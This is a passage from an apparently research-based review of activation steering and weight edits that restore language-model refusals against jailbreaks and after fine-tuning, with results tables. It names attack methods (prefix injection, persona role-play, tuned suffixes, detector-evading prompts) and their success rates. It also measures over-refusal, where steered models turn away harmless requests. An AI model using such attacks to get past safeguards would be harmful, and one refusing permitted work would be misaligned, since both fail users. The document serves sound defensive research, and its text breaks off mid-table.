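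These results don't show which of the two methods works better. The tests used the same three models and shared six of their seven attacks, but the models behaved very differently even without steering. Unsteered Qwen 2.5 7B refused 92% of the persona prompts in the AdaSteer paper and 25% in the AlphaSteer paper. Small differences in prompts or settings evidently change refusal rates by as much as many of the reported gains.

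### A better vector instead of a gate

Choosing the vector differently can also improve steering, without gating. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CC-Delta, which applies the same fixed push to every prompt. To choose the vector, CC-Delta compares the sparse autoencoder features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same request inside a jailbreak template. It uses only the features on the words of the request, so the difference should reflect what the jailbreak does to the representation of the request, regardless of what the template is about.

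They first dropped features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, since such changes probably reflect general style. Among the rest, they used a statistical test to keep features that shifted consistently in one direction, and ranked them by the size of the typical shift relative to its spread. Steering adds the average shift δ back to the top features. The software encodes the activation, shifts the chosen features, decodes the result, and restores whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Decoding is a weighted sum of feature directions, so everything except the shift cancels out:

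h' = h + α(δ₁d₁ + δ₂d₂ + …)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions of the chosen features. The operator can compute the sum once, so doesn't need the autoencoder while the model runs.

The researchers chose the features using five template attacks and tested them on thirteen attacks in all, in four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The other attacks included some that reword the whole request and one in which another model keeps revising the prompt based on the target's replies. In all four models, CC-Delta gave more safety for a given loss of ability than adding an ordinary average difference to the activations. It usually used tens or hundreds of features. Without both the word-by-word comparison and the statistical selection, the models became safe but much less useful. Applying the same comparison directly to activations, without the autoencoder, did not improve safety.

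This complicates Joad and colleagues' finding that different refusal directions all increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A vector that represents the effect of jailbreaks may be more selective than one that represents refusal. But Assogba and colleagues measured ability by general knowledge, instruction following and fluency, which don't show whether the model refuses harmless prompts that sound alarming. Instruction following fell most, roughly in line with the gain in safety. For three of the four models, a form of adversarial training reached higher peak safety than CC-Delta, though the operator can't adjust its strength afterwards.

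### A gate in a model without attention

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the standard design, which use attention to move information between tokens. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan tested their probe-based gate on Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which instead carries information forward in a running internal state. The probe scores each prompt once and sets the steering for the whole reply. Checking again at every token would keep the gate open, because the tokens after a flagged prompt also score as harmful.

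Their comparison shows clearly what a gate contributes:

| Measure | No steering | Steering every prompt | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of prefix injection | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| Success of persona role-play | 81.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Success of fictional framing | 87% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts refused | 12% | 86% | 12% |

The direction determines how many attacks fail, and the gate prevents the extra refusals. Persona role-play remains a problem. In the transformer Mistral 7B, the gate had no effect on it, but cut the success rate of prefix injection, which tries to make the reply open with agreeable words, from 98% to 14%.

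Steering worked only when Bosco and Srinivasan computed the direction from the output that a layer is about to add to the residual stream. When they computed it from the accumulated residual stream, as CAST does, steering turned most replies to harmful prompts into repetitive text. The automatic judge classified this text as harmful compliance, so the measured attack success rate was 100% even though few of the replies were coherent. It made little difference where they added the direction.

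The 12% figure understates over-refusal on other kinds of prompt, because the probe was trained on prompts like those in the test. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, the gated model refused 46% of harmless requests. The probe wrongly flagged only 21% of them, so many of the refusals must have come from the model itself.

A simpler system that returns a fixed refusal message whenever the same detector fires stopped attacks just as well as gated steering. It also refused almost the same share of the hard OR-Bench prompts, 47.5%. Once a detector flags a prompt as harmful, steering the model to refuse may therefore add little protection. Bosco and Srinivasan accept this and present the gate as a test of the direction, which also transferred between different model designs.

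Steering could still produce a more useful reply than a fixed message. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a selective method that steers the model both to refuse and to offer a constructive alternative, coordinating the two as the model writes. The continuous methods can also steer only slightly when a prompt is doubtful, whereas a fixed message either replaces the whole reply or isn't used.

### What the harm reading picks up

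Every gate depends on a harm reading that stays accurate under a jailbreak. AdaSteer's results on Llama are encouraging. Prompts from each of the seven attacks averaged on the harmful side of the axis, from −13 for ciphers to −26 for requests rewritten as code or document tasks. Harmless prompts averaged on the other side, at 18 for XSTest and 6 for everyday instructions. The everyday instructions were closer to the jailbreaks than XSTest's alarming-sounding prompts were, probably because the researchers built the axis from harmless prompts that sound alarming.

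These are group averages, so little can be inferred from them about individual prompts. They are also in some tension with Chua and colleagues' finding that rewording a prompt and disguising it as code can hide the harm signal on the prompt. The two papers use different attacks, directions and layers, so each result could hold for its own case.

A reading might also reflect the jailbreak template instead of the request inside it. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this by wrapping harmless requests in jailbreak templates. Their probe at first flagged 78% as harmful, but flagged none after they added wrapped harmless prompts to its training data. The harmless benchmarks for AdaSteer and AlphaSteer contain everyday instructions, questions that sound alarming or mathematics problems, but no harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. Some of their success could therefore come from detecting templates.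 That would still stop those attacks, but it would also lead the model to refuse harmless role-play requests, and it would fail against a new attack that looks different.

Attackers who know about a gate can sometimes tune a prompt to get past its detector. Such attacks worked against a transformer but hardly at all against Falcon-Mamba.

### Larger and newer models

Evidence on large current models is limited. AdaSteer worked in Qwen 2.5 models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, but Zhao, Guo and colleagues did not test it above 30 billion. Sheng and colleagues leave open how AlphaSteer affects larger models and reasoning models.

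The experiments by Shah and colleagues come closest to filling this gap. Besides Qwen3 8B, they steered four other reasoning models, each with directions taken from its own trained version. Steering also restored refusals in Qwen3 1.7B but worked less well in other model families. Gemma 4 E4B refused about 34% of jailbreaks at a strength of 10. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest of the five, refused 53% at a strength of 400, and its replies in the accompanying test of false refusals failed a manual check. Shah and colleagues suggest that its mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network, may be responsible.

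These weaker results come from applying the same steering to every prompt, which the gated methods were designed to replace. The researchers also did not find a strength at which steering worked cleanly in Gemma or GPT-OSS, so a better setting may exist. A gate could reduce false refusals in these models, but it would not help with jailbreaks that the model still answers under full steering.

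## Can steering restore refusals lost to fine-tuning?

Unlike a jailbreak, which affects one conversation, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so any refusals it weakens are weaker for every user, even those who don't attempt a jailbreak. Fine-tuning may also move the refusal direction, in which case a vector computed from the original model might no longer work.

### What fine-tuning damages

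In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured this movement in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. They trained each model for ten passes through a mixture of logical reasoning problems and general conversations. During training, they repeatedly recomputed the refusal direction and took its cosine similarity with the direction from before training. The direction drifted steadily in all three models, with the sharpest shift within about the first pass. Drift increased with depth in the Llama models. In Qwen, it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong in the deepest ones.

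Drift could be a harmless side effect of training, so Du and colleagues tested whether limiting it would preserve refusals. They added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + c × |reading now − reading before training|

The reading is the activation's projection onto the original refusal direction, and the penalty covers every layer and every token of the training replies. With c at 0.1 or 0.2, the direction typically drifted less and the models stayed safer, with no loss on the task. With c at 1 or 2, the models were safer still but learned less from the training. This supports a causal link but doesn't prove one, because the penalty also limits how much the activations themselves change, and that might be what preserves the refusals.

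*RefusalGuard* tracks the damage to refusals in Llama 3.1 8B during training on only ten harmful examples. As training went on, harmful prompts produced weaker activations within the original refusal cone, the cone moved, and more of each training update fell inside it. The attack success rate rose at the same time, so the results don't show which change caused the rise. Harmless training data may have milder effects.

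Refusals may still depend on the direction even when the cosine similarity is low. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore measures how far the direction has turned, then erases the current direction and counts how many refusals disappear.

For harmless data, the most detailed picture comes from Chhabra and colleagues, who compared Llama 2 7B Chat with a version that others had fine-tuned on medical text. They ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through both models and measured how well the two groups separated at layer 13:

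separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / typical spread within a group

Separation was lower in the fine-tuned model along all three directions tested: the original model's refusal direction, the fine-tuned model's own direction, and a new difference-in-means direction.

They also measured how much layer 13 adds along a refusal direction when the prompt is harmful. The fine-tuned model added about a quarter less than the original. Changed weights in layer 13 or changed inputs from earlier layers could cause this. With the same inputs, the two models' layer 13 weights added almost the same amount, so nearly all of the loss came from earlier layers.

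A later layer could make up the shortfall, as in the suffix attack that Arditi and colleagues traced. The finding is also compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result that the harm signal survives even harmful fine-tuning, because they measured that signal at the last instruction token and not along a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. But the detailed comparison covers only one pair of models.

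### How the original safety training affects steering

Models also differ in how they learned to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* applies its three training methods (imitating example replies, reasoning in writing before deciding, and learning from preferences between replies) to the same base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. In all three models, the refusal directions from the imitation and preference methods were more similar to each other than to the direction from the reasoning method.

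The researchers then added each model's refusal direction in one of two places: the five layers where harmful and harmless activations differed most, or the five layers with the largest measured effect on refusal. On 250 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell by these amounts:

| Model and training | Layers with the largest difference | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, with reasoning | 18.8 points | 5.8 points |
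| Gemma, imitation | 8 points | 4.6 points |
| Qwen, imitation | 28.2 points | 10.8 points |

Steering worked better at the layers where the two kinds of prompts are furthest apart than at the layers that seem to carry out the refusal, which often come later. Training method also mattered. At the same strength, steering was more than twice as effective on the Gemma model trained on reasoning as on the one trained by imitation.

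Steering failed on Llama under every training method. At a strength of 10, it reduced the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 35.5% to zero with imitation training, from 31.5% to 4% with reasoning training and from 28.5% to zero with preference training. Gemma's accuracy stayed stable. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* tested freshly trained models, not ones that had lost their refusals, but its results fairly clearly suggest that, in repairs too, a layer and strength that suit one model can ruin another of the same size.

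### Writing the direction into the weights

Ordinary steering needs software that adds a vector every time the model runs, and someone who publishes a fine-tuned model can't count on the people who download it to use that software. Preventing fine-tuning from weakening refusals isn't always possible either. In *SafeTune*, a library of repair methods, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out that methods that constrain fine-tuning need the training data, so only someone who still controls the training can use them.

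Another option is to train the finished model to refuse again. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that fully retraining models on a small set of safety examples raised refusals, but often also made the models refuse harmless requests and perform worse on other tasks. The paper's method instead edits individual components of the model.

Weight edits build the steering into the model, so it needs no extra software. Each layer contains matrices whose output goes straight into the residual stream. Such a matrix W turns a list of numbers x into Wx, and adding a suitable matrix to W adds a multiple of the refusal direction to that output.

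Rank-one safety injection, or ROSI, is a simple version. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, compute a difference-in-means direction s from 50 pairs of prompts, rescale it to length one, and change every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W' = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W. "Rank-one" means that whatever the input, the added matrix can only push along the single direction s. For an input x, the new output is

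W'x = Wx + α (w̄ · x) s

Because w̄ is the average row of W, w̄ · x is the average of the numbers in Wx. This is meant to give a typical input a small push towards refusal. But the average doesn't measure harm, and the formula allows it to be negative. The push varies with the input, but it doesn't switch on only for harmful inputs.

ROSI worked better than that might suggest. On 550 plain harmful requests, Yi 6B Chat went from 81% safe replies to 99.5%. On a collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate for Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 91% to 37%. The test closest to lost refusals used four Dolphin models, whose developers had deliberately trained them to ignore safety:

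| Dolphin model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Success of persona jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24% → 46% | 90% → 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50% → 86% | 90% → 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% → 100% | 90% → 82% |
| Mistral 24B | 64% → 92% | 81% → 64% |

After the edit, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded safely to every plain harmful request, but persona jailbreaks still worked four times out of five. A repair that restores safe responses to all plain requests can therefore leave a model almost as easy to jailbreak as before.

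These models refused so rarely that they had almost no refusal direction to extract. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore gave them written instructions to reject harmful requests while computing s, then removed the instructions for testing. When s was computed without the instructions, ROSI made three of the four models less safe. The fourth, the Llama 3.1 8B version, still improved to 89%, perhaps because it had kept some of its original refusal signal.

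### How SPECTRA works

Spectral refusal alignment (SPECTRA) avoids the extraction problem by taking the refusal direction r₁ from the model before fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues then write r₁ into the attention output matrix, the MLP output matrix, or both, in one layer of the fine-tuned model. The method also tries to push the model toward refusal only on harmful prompts.

To do so, they run harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and collect the inputs to W as the columns of a matrix X. The product WX then holds everything W writes on those examples. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the ρ directions that account for the largest part of these outputs. With those directions as the columns of U, the matrix

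Π = UUᵀ

keeps the part of any output that lies in this "harmful" subspace and removes the rest. The edit is

W' = W + α r₁ r₁ᵀ Π W

What this does to an input x follows by substitution. Write h = Wx for the output before the edit. Then

W'x = Wx + α r₁ r₁ᵀ Π Wx = h + α (r₁ · Πh) r₁

The part in front of the last r₁ is a single number, which Chhabra and colleagues call β:

h' = h + β r₁, with β = α (r₁ · Πh)

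A permanent change to the weights is thus exactly equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the input. It has the form h' = h + g(h) r, like the gated methods for jailbreaks, but the gate g(h) is part of the model.

For example, suppose outputs have three numbers, and harmful prompts mostly use the first two, so Π sets the third to zero. Let r₁ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one, and α = 0.5. For a harmful prompt with h = (4, 2, 1), Πh = (4, 2, 0), so r₁ · Πh = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and β = 1.2. Steering raises the output's component along r₁ from 3.2 to 4.4.

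| Prompt | Output h | Reading before | β without Π | β with Π | Reading after, with Π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 2, 1) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Harmless but alarming | (3, 2, 1) | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary | (0.5, 3, 2) | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 2.05 |
| Jailbreak that removes the signal | (0, 2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The projection protects the ordinary prompt from a sizeable push, but it protects the alarming one much less. The jailbroken prompt gets no push because SPECTRA multiplies an existing signal, and here the signal is gone. If the first number were negative, β would be negative too, and the edit would push away from refusal. The method suits the medical Llama model well because about three quarters of the signal remained.

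The proof establishes the form of the steering, but it doesn't show that β is small for harmless prompts. Chhabra and colleagues argue that harmless outputs are less likely to lie in the harmful subspace. But that subspace is large, with 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions in two of their Llama models and 3,096 in the third. Harmful and harmless prompts are both ordinary language, so they presumably share much of the subspace. Unlike AlphaSteer's projection, SPECTRA's doesn't remove the directions that harmless prompts use. Much of SPECTRA's selectivity may therefore come from r₁ itself, because the model writes more along r₁ when a prompt is harmful. The broader premise is also in dispute, as Seth and colleagues cite evidence that changes for safety and changes for capability don't separate neatly within the weights.

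The effect of the reported strengths, between 0.01 and 0.1, depends on the length of r₁, because the formula uses r₁ as the raw difference between averages. With a direction of length one, these strengths would change the signal by about 10% at most, but a long r₁ would make the effect much larger.

### Why the original model's direction worked better

It seems natural to steer a fine-tuned model with its own refusal direction, r₂. Chhabra and colleagues tested both directions on the medical Llama model, leaving out the projection so that only the direction and the layer varied. Automatically tuned suffixes succeeded 31% of the time before any edit. Afterwards the rates were:

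| Direction | Edit at layer 13 | Edit at layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's, r₁ | 4% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model's, r₂ | 25% | 27% |
| Difference, r₂ − r₁ | 4% | 18% |

The selection procedure found r₁ at layer 14 of the original model and r₂ at layer 13 of the fine-tuned model. The best choice therefore combined the original model's direction (r₁) with the layer selected in the fine-tuned model (13).

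Fine-tuning had weakened the signals along r₁ and r₂ by similar amounts, so damage to r₂ doesn't explain the gap. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the gap to selectivity, which they measured as the average size of r · Πh on harmful prompts divided by its average size on harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses the first word of its reply, this ratio was high for r₁ and only slightly above 1 for r₂. Pushing along r₁ therefore affected mainly harmful prompts at that token.

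Part of the explanation may be that the procedure took r₁ from that same last token but r₂ from four tokens earlier, where neither direction was selective. Taking r₂ from the last token might have worked better. The result for the difference vector also fits the account poorly. Reversing the sign of a direction leaves this kind of edit unchanged, so r₂ − r₁ has the same effect as r₁ − r₂, the part of the original direction that the new one lacks. The difference vector stopped suffixes as well as r₁ did, although plain harmful requests then succeeded 3% of the time instead of never. Moving the edit by one layer raised the success of suffixes from 4% to 20%, so good settings may be hard to find without testing for them.

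Another result also favors using a direction from before fine-tuning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a defense that, like ReFAT, erases the refusal direction at random during training. It reports that directions recomputed during training were unstable and often failed to control refusals, and that a direction fixed in advance was good enough.

### Results on five fine-tuned models

Chhabra and colleagues applied the full method to three publicly available fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B Chat and two of Gemma 2 9B, all made by others. The table gives attack success rates before and after the edit. "In-field" requests are harmful requests, made without a jailbreak, about the subject the model was fine-tuned for, such as finance.

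| Model | Plain harmful requests | In-field harmful requests | Tuned suffixes | Template search | Prompts revised by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0% → 0% | 29% → 12% | 31% → 6% | 9% → 0% | 22% → 0% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 17% → 7% | 66% → 43% | 15% → 13% | 58% → 0% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8% → 7% | 62% → 47% | 8% → 8% | 28% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1% → 0% | 20% → 5% | 36% → 0% | 69% → 7% | 36% → 0% |
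| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 72% → 7% | 66% → 1% | 65% → 0% | 8% → 10% |

Four of the five models already refused all or nearly all of the plain requests, so only the Gemma finance model had much room to improve there. Most of the improvement was in resistance to attacks. The attack tests were fairly demanding, since the researchers tuned new suffixes against the repaired models instead of reusing old ones. Gemma improved far more than Llama, and the Llama finance model changed little except against prompts revised by another model.

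The in-field column may matter more in practice. The Gemma finance model answered 72% of harmful finance requests before the edit and 7% after it, even though the edit used no examples from finance. General safety tests missed most of the model's weakness on these requests.

These results may not reflect restored refusals, because the tables compare each fine-tuned model with its repaired version but not with the original chat model. If Llama 2 was already vulnerable to suffixes before fine-tuning, SPECTRA made it more resistant than the original model instead of restoring lost refusals. The classifier behind most of the figures would also count nonsense as a success, but the repaired models probably didn't produce much of it, because they mostly scored within a few points of the unrepaired ones on standard benchmarks.

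### False refusals compared with other methods

Chhabra and colleagues also gave each model 1,000 everyday instructions before and after several repairs. They compared SPECTRA with adding a refusal vector to every prompt, with CAST, ROSI and Steer2Edit, and with SafeMERGE, which merges models in selected layers. The figures are the increase in false refusals, in percentage points:

| Method | Gemma finance | Gemma medical | Llama finance | Llama law | Llama medical | Average |
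|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 91.2 | 88.9 | 93.4 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 94.0 |
| CAST | 55.8 | 65.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 63.8 | 61.9 |
| Steer2Edit | 18.8 | 17.4 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 16.4 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 19.1 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| ROSI | 7.3 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| SPECTRA | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SPECTRA's result is impressive, especially for the Gemma finance model, which became much safer while refusing only 1.3% more everyday instructions. The ranking of the other methods is less reliable. The comparison doesn't include how many attacks each one stopped, so a method with more false refusals might also have been safer. An increase of 94 points means the model refused nearly everything, which weaker steering would presumably have avoided. The CAST figures are especially odd because false refusals rose by only one or two points in Lee and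 colleagues' own tests. Chhabra and colleagues tuned SPECTRA's strength and rank separately for each model, and equally careful tuning might have helped the other methods.

ROSI's figures are closer to those of its developers. Compliance with 512 everyday instructions changed by between +1 and −7 points across nine ordinary chat models, and fell most in a model with half a billion parameters.

More broadly, Seth and colleagues write that results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers typically test a repair on their own damaged model, with their own judge and their own versions of competing methods.

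The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless prompts for computing r₁. Few of them sound dangerous. In the worked example, harmless requests that sound dangerous get a larger push than other harmless requests, and SPECTRA has no published result on XSTest or a similar set.

### A larger set of public models

Five models is a small sample of the many thousands that people have fine-tuned and shared. Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a broader sample in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They also extract a direction once from the original chat model, but package it as a small adapter that an operator can attach to any fine-tuned version of that model and later remove. They scored each model on harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability, using 15 public benchmarks.

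Eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B had an average safety score 4.9 points below the original's. The adapter raised that average by 8.5 points, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. This is good evidence that one direction can work across a family of models. The average loss is somewhat inflated because one of the eight is the base model from before chat training, which had no trained refusals to lose. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

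The losses were also uneven. One fine-tuned model's safety score fell by 14 points, several fell by 1 to 3, and another rose by 6. Among the relatives of Qwen3 1.7B, safety didn't fall on average. Their main problem was refusing too many harmless requests, which strengthening refusal doesn't fix. The adapter still raised their safety scores above the original's, but with a sharper trade-off against over-refusal and general ability. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the adapter withstands attackers who know about it.

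An operator should therefore measure how fine-tuning changed a particular model before trying to repair it. Some fine-tuned models have lost no refusals, and trying to repair them may do more harm than good.

### Whether weight repairs survive more training

People often fine-tune a downloaded model again. The published tests of ROSI and SPECTRA stop at the repaired model, so the best evidence comes from edits with other purposes. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusals and another shortened replies. They then trained the edited models further, either on example replies or with a reward model that scored the replies. The averages were:

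| Measure | Original | After the edit | After training on examples | After training with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of replies, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Training on examples undid 69% of the first edit's effect, although only about one example in a thousand contained a refusal. Yet across all the runs, further training reversed at most 0.79% of the change to the weights. The models had apparently learned another way to refuse, so the presence of an edit in the weights is weak evidence that it still works.

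The edit that shortens replies is the closer analogy to a safety repair, because it strengthens a direction using SPECTRA's formula without the projection. After training on examples, the edit kept its full effect in three Llama models, but only 29% of it in Qwen3 14B and none in SOLAR 10.7B. Results varied this much even though the training data contained little that opposed short replies. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning also partly reversed edits meant to stop image generators from producing unsafe pictures.

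Glass and colleagues conclude that an edited behavior lasts unless training pushes against it. Harmless fine-tuning data might still weaken a refusal repair, even though it rarely contains harmful requests, because the same kind of data weakened the original refusals. SPECTRA's repair is also vulnerable because β depends on the signal from earlier layers, which fine-tuning had reduced in the medical Llama model. Another round of training could reduce that signal again, and the repair would then add less even if the edited weights stayed the same.

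Glass and colleagues recommend testing the model again after each round of training. If refusals have weakened, the repair is easy to repeat, because SPECTRA needs no training and an operator can detach an adapter before fine-tuning and reattach it afterwards. However, the repair may then need a different layer and strength, and it could fail if refusals no longer depend on the old direction.

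## What steering costs in over-refusal and capability

Most requests to a chat model are harmless, so a small rise in over-refusal can affect more people than a large gain in safety. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 500 are harmful. Steering raises refusals of harmful requests from 40% to 90%, and over-refusal from 2% to 7%:

| Requests | Number | Refused before | Refused after | Increase |
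|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 200 | 450 | 250 |
| Harmless | 99,500 | 1,990 | 6,965 | 4,975 |

For every extra harmful request it refuses, the model turns away about 20 more harmless ones. The ratio is

(rise in over-refusal × harmless requests) / (rise in harmful refusals × harmful requests)

so it depends heavily on the traffic. With 5,000 harmful requests instead of 500, it would be about two. Whether 20 to one is acceptable depends on how much damage the harmful requests could do and how easily the other users can get their answers elsewhere.

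It also matters which harmless requests the model refuses. Suppose 1% of them sound alarming, and steering makes the model refuse half of those while leaving the rest alone. The refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts might then rise by 50 points, but the model would refuse only about 500 more of every 100,000 harmless requests. Most of those refusals would affect a few groups, such as nurses and security staff.

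Steering has a second cost, because a model that still answers may answer worse.

### Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured over-refusal and capability loss from steering in Phi-3 Mini, a small model with extensive safety training. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after the sixth layer. To find a refusal feature, they took one refusal of a plainly dangerous request and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two of its tokens. They then amplified each feature separately on 250 test prompts and chose the one that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

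They amplified the feature by fixing its activation at a constant c for every token. Since they also restored whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, this amounts to

h' = h + (c − z)d

where z is the feature's usual activation and d is its direction. The strength of this push varies with the prompt, but in an unhelpful way. A harmful request that already activates the feature gets a smaller push, while a harmless request that doesn't activate it gets the full c.

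The last column of the table shows a version that applied steering only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. The WildGuard test set includes many prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Measure | No steering | c = 10 | c = 12 | c = 12, flagged prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
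| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

The steered model scored lower on the exams because it answered more questions incorrectly, not because it refused them. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a benchmark question. On MMLU, it picked option C far more often than the other options.

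Amplifying a feature connected with Western philosophy, rather than safety, could lower benchmark scores even further. In one reply, the model wrote that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying any single feature this strongly may disrupt later layers.

At one steering setting, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K fell from 79% to 7%, while its refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose only from 8% to 9.6%. Someone who checked only for over-refusal would have missed the drop in math accuracy.

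Unlike steering, a written instruction to behave safely hardly affected Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score, but it raised the model's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts to 55%, more than the strongest steering did.

The results with the classifier show that most of the over-refusal and capability loss came from steering the model on prompts that didn't need it. The classifier missed some unsafe prompts, so the model refused fewer unsafe prompts than under constant steering. The classifier also came from the same project as the WildGuard prompts, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

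Weaker steering also helped against some attacks. Holding two features at c = 4 cut the success rate of attacks using automatically tuned suffixes from 54% to 13%. At this setting, MMLU accuracy fell by three points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly.

Later methods gate steering using the model's own activations, as AdaSteer and AlphaSteer do, or choose features more carefully, as CC-Delta does. The 2024 figures are therefore reasonable evidence of the risks of steering strongly on every prompt, but a poor estimate of how much selective steering now increases over-refusal or reduces capability.

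### Testing the neighbors of a failure

Selective methods appear to do well on everyday instructions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *PatchBench*, using prompts that closely resemble the ones a repair should block.

The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections and removed duplicates and unsuitable items, which left 15,314. They gave each prompt to eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. An automatic classifier flagged 6,380 replies as harmful help, and a language model ranked these by comparing pairs. The researchers then read the top 200 replies for each model and kept the 50 clearest failures, for a total of 400. Every test case is therefore a request that the model answered, whereas many jailbreak tests include prompts that the model already refuses.

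For each failure, a language model wrote 29 variants:

- Nineteen keep the harmful request but change its form. They include ten paraphrases, two translations, and versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling.
- Five keep the structure of the request but replace the harmful content with something harmless.
- Five reuse its alarming words in a harmless question.

Canesse and colleagues report two scores. One is the share of harmful prompts refused, counting the original and its 19 harmful variants. The other is the share of the ten harmless variants that the model does not refuse. They compared four methods on one model from each family, and later added Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. In each cell, the first figure is for harmful prompts refused and the second for harmless prompts not refused, both in percent:

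| Model | No steering | Steering every prompt | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
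| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

All the methods made the models refuse many more harmful prompts, including reworded ones. In one of the best results, AlphaSteer more than doubled Qwen's refusals of harmful prompts while raising its refusals of harmless ones by only about four percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, even the most selective method raised refusals of the harmless variants from 3% to 26%. AdaSteer raised them to 35%, although its developers had found that it reduced over-refusal in the same model.

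CAST used the same refusal vector and strength as steering every prompt, so the difference between those two columns is the effect of the gate. In Gemma, the gate raised the share of harmless prompts not refused from 28% to 77%, but refusals of harmful prompts fell from 87% to 59%. In Llama 4 Scout, the gate lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 18 points and barely raised the share of harmless prompts not refused, because steering every prompt had added few refusals of harmless prompts.

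No method was best everywhere. AlphaSteer beat CAST on both scores in the four smaller models, but in Llama 4 Scout it refused more harmless prompts than any other method. A ranking found on small models may therefore not hold for a larger one.

The researchers chose each method's settings using separate prompts of the same kinds as the test prompts, so someone who tunes on everyday instructions alone might see more false refusals. But the researchers also fixed the steering layers in advance to save time and retrained parts of the methods on their own data, so a more careful setup might do better.

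The overall ranking of the methods stayed the same when GPT-4o wrote the variants. The average share of harmless prompts not refused under CAST fell from 80% to 74%, while the averages for the other methods moved by two points or less. The automatic classifier that counted refusals agreed with human labels on 92.6% of 202 replies. More of its errors were missed refusals than false positives, so true over-refusal is probably slightly higher than measured.

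### Why general ability can look unchanged

Canesse and colleagues also gave the four smaller models the MMLU exam. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
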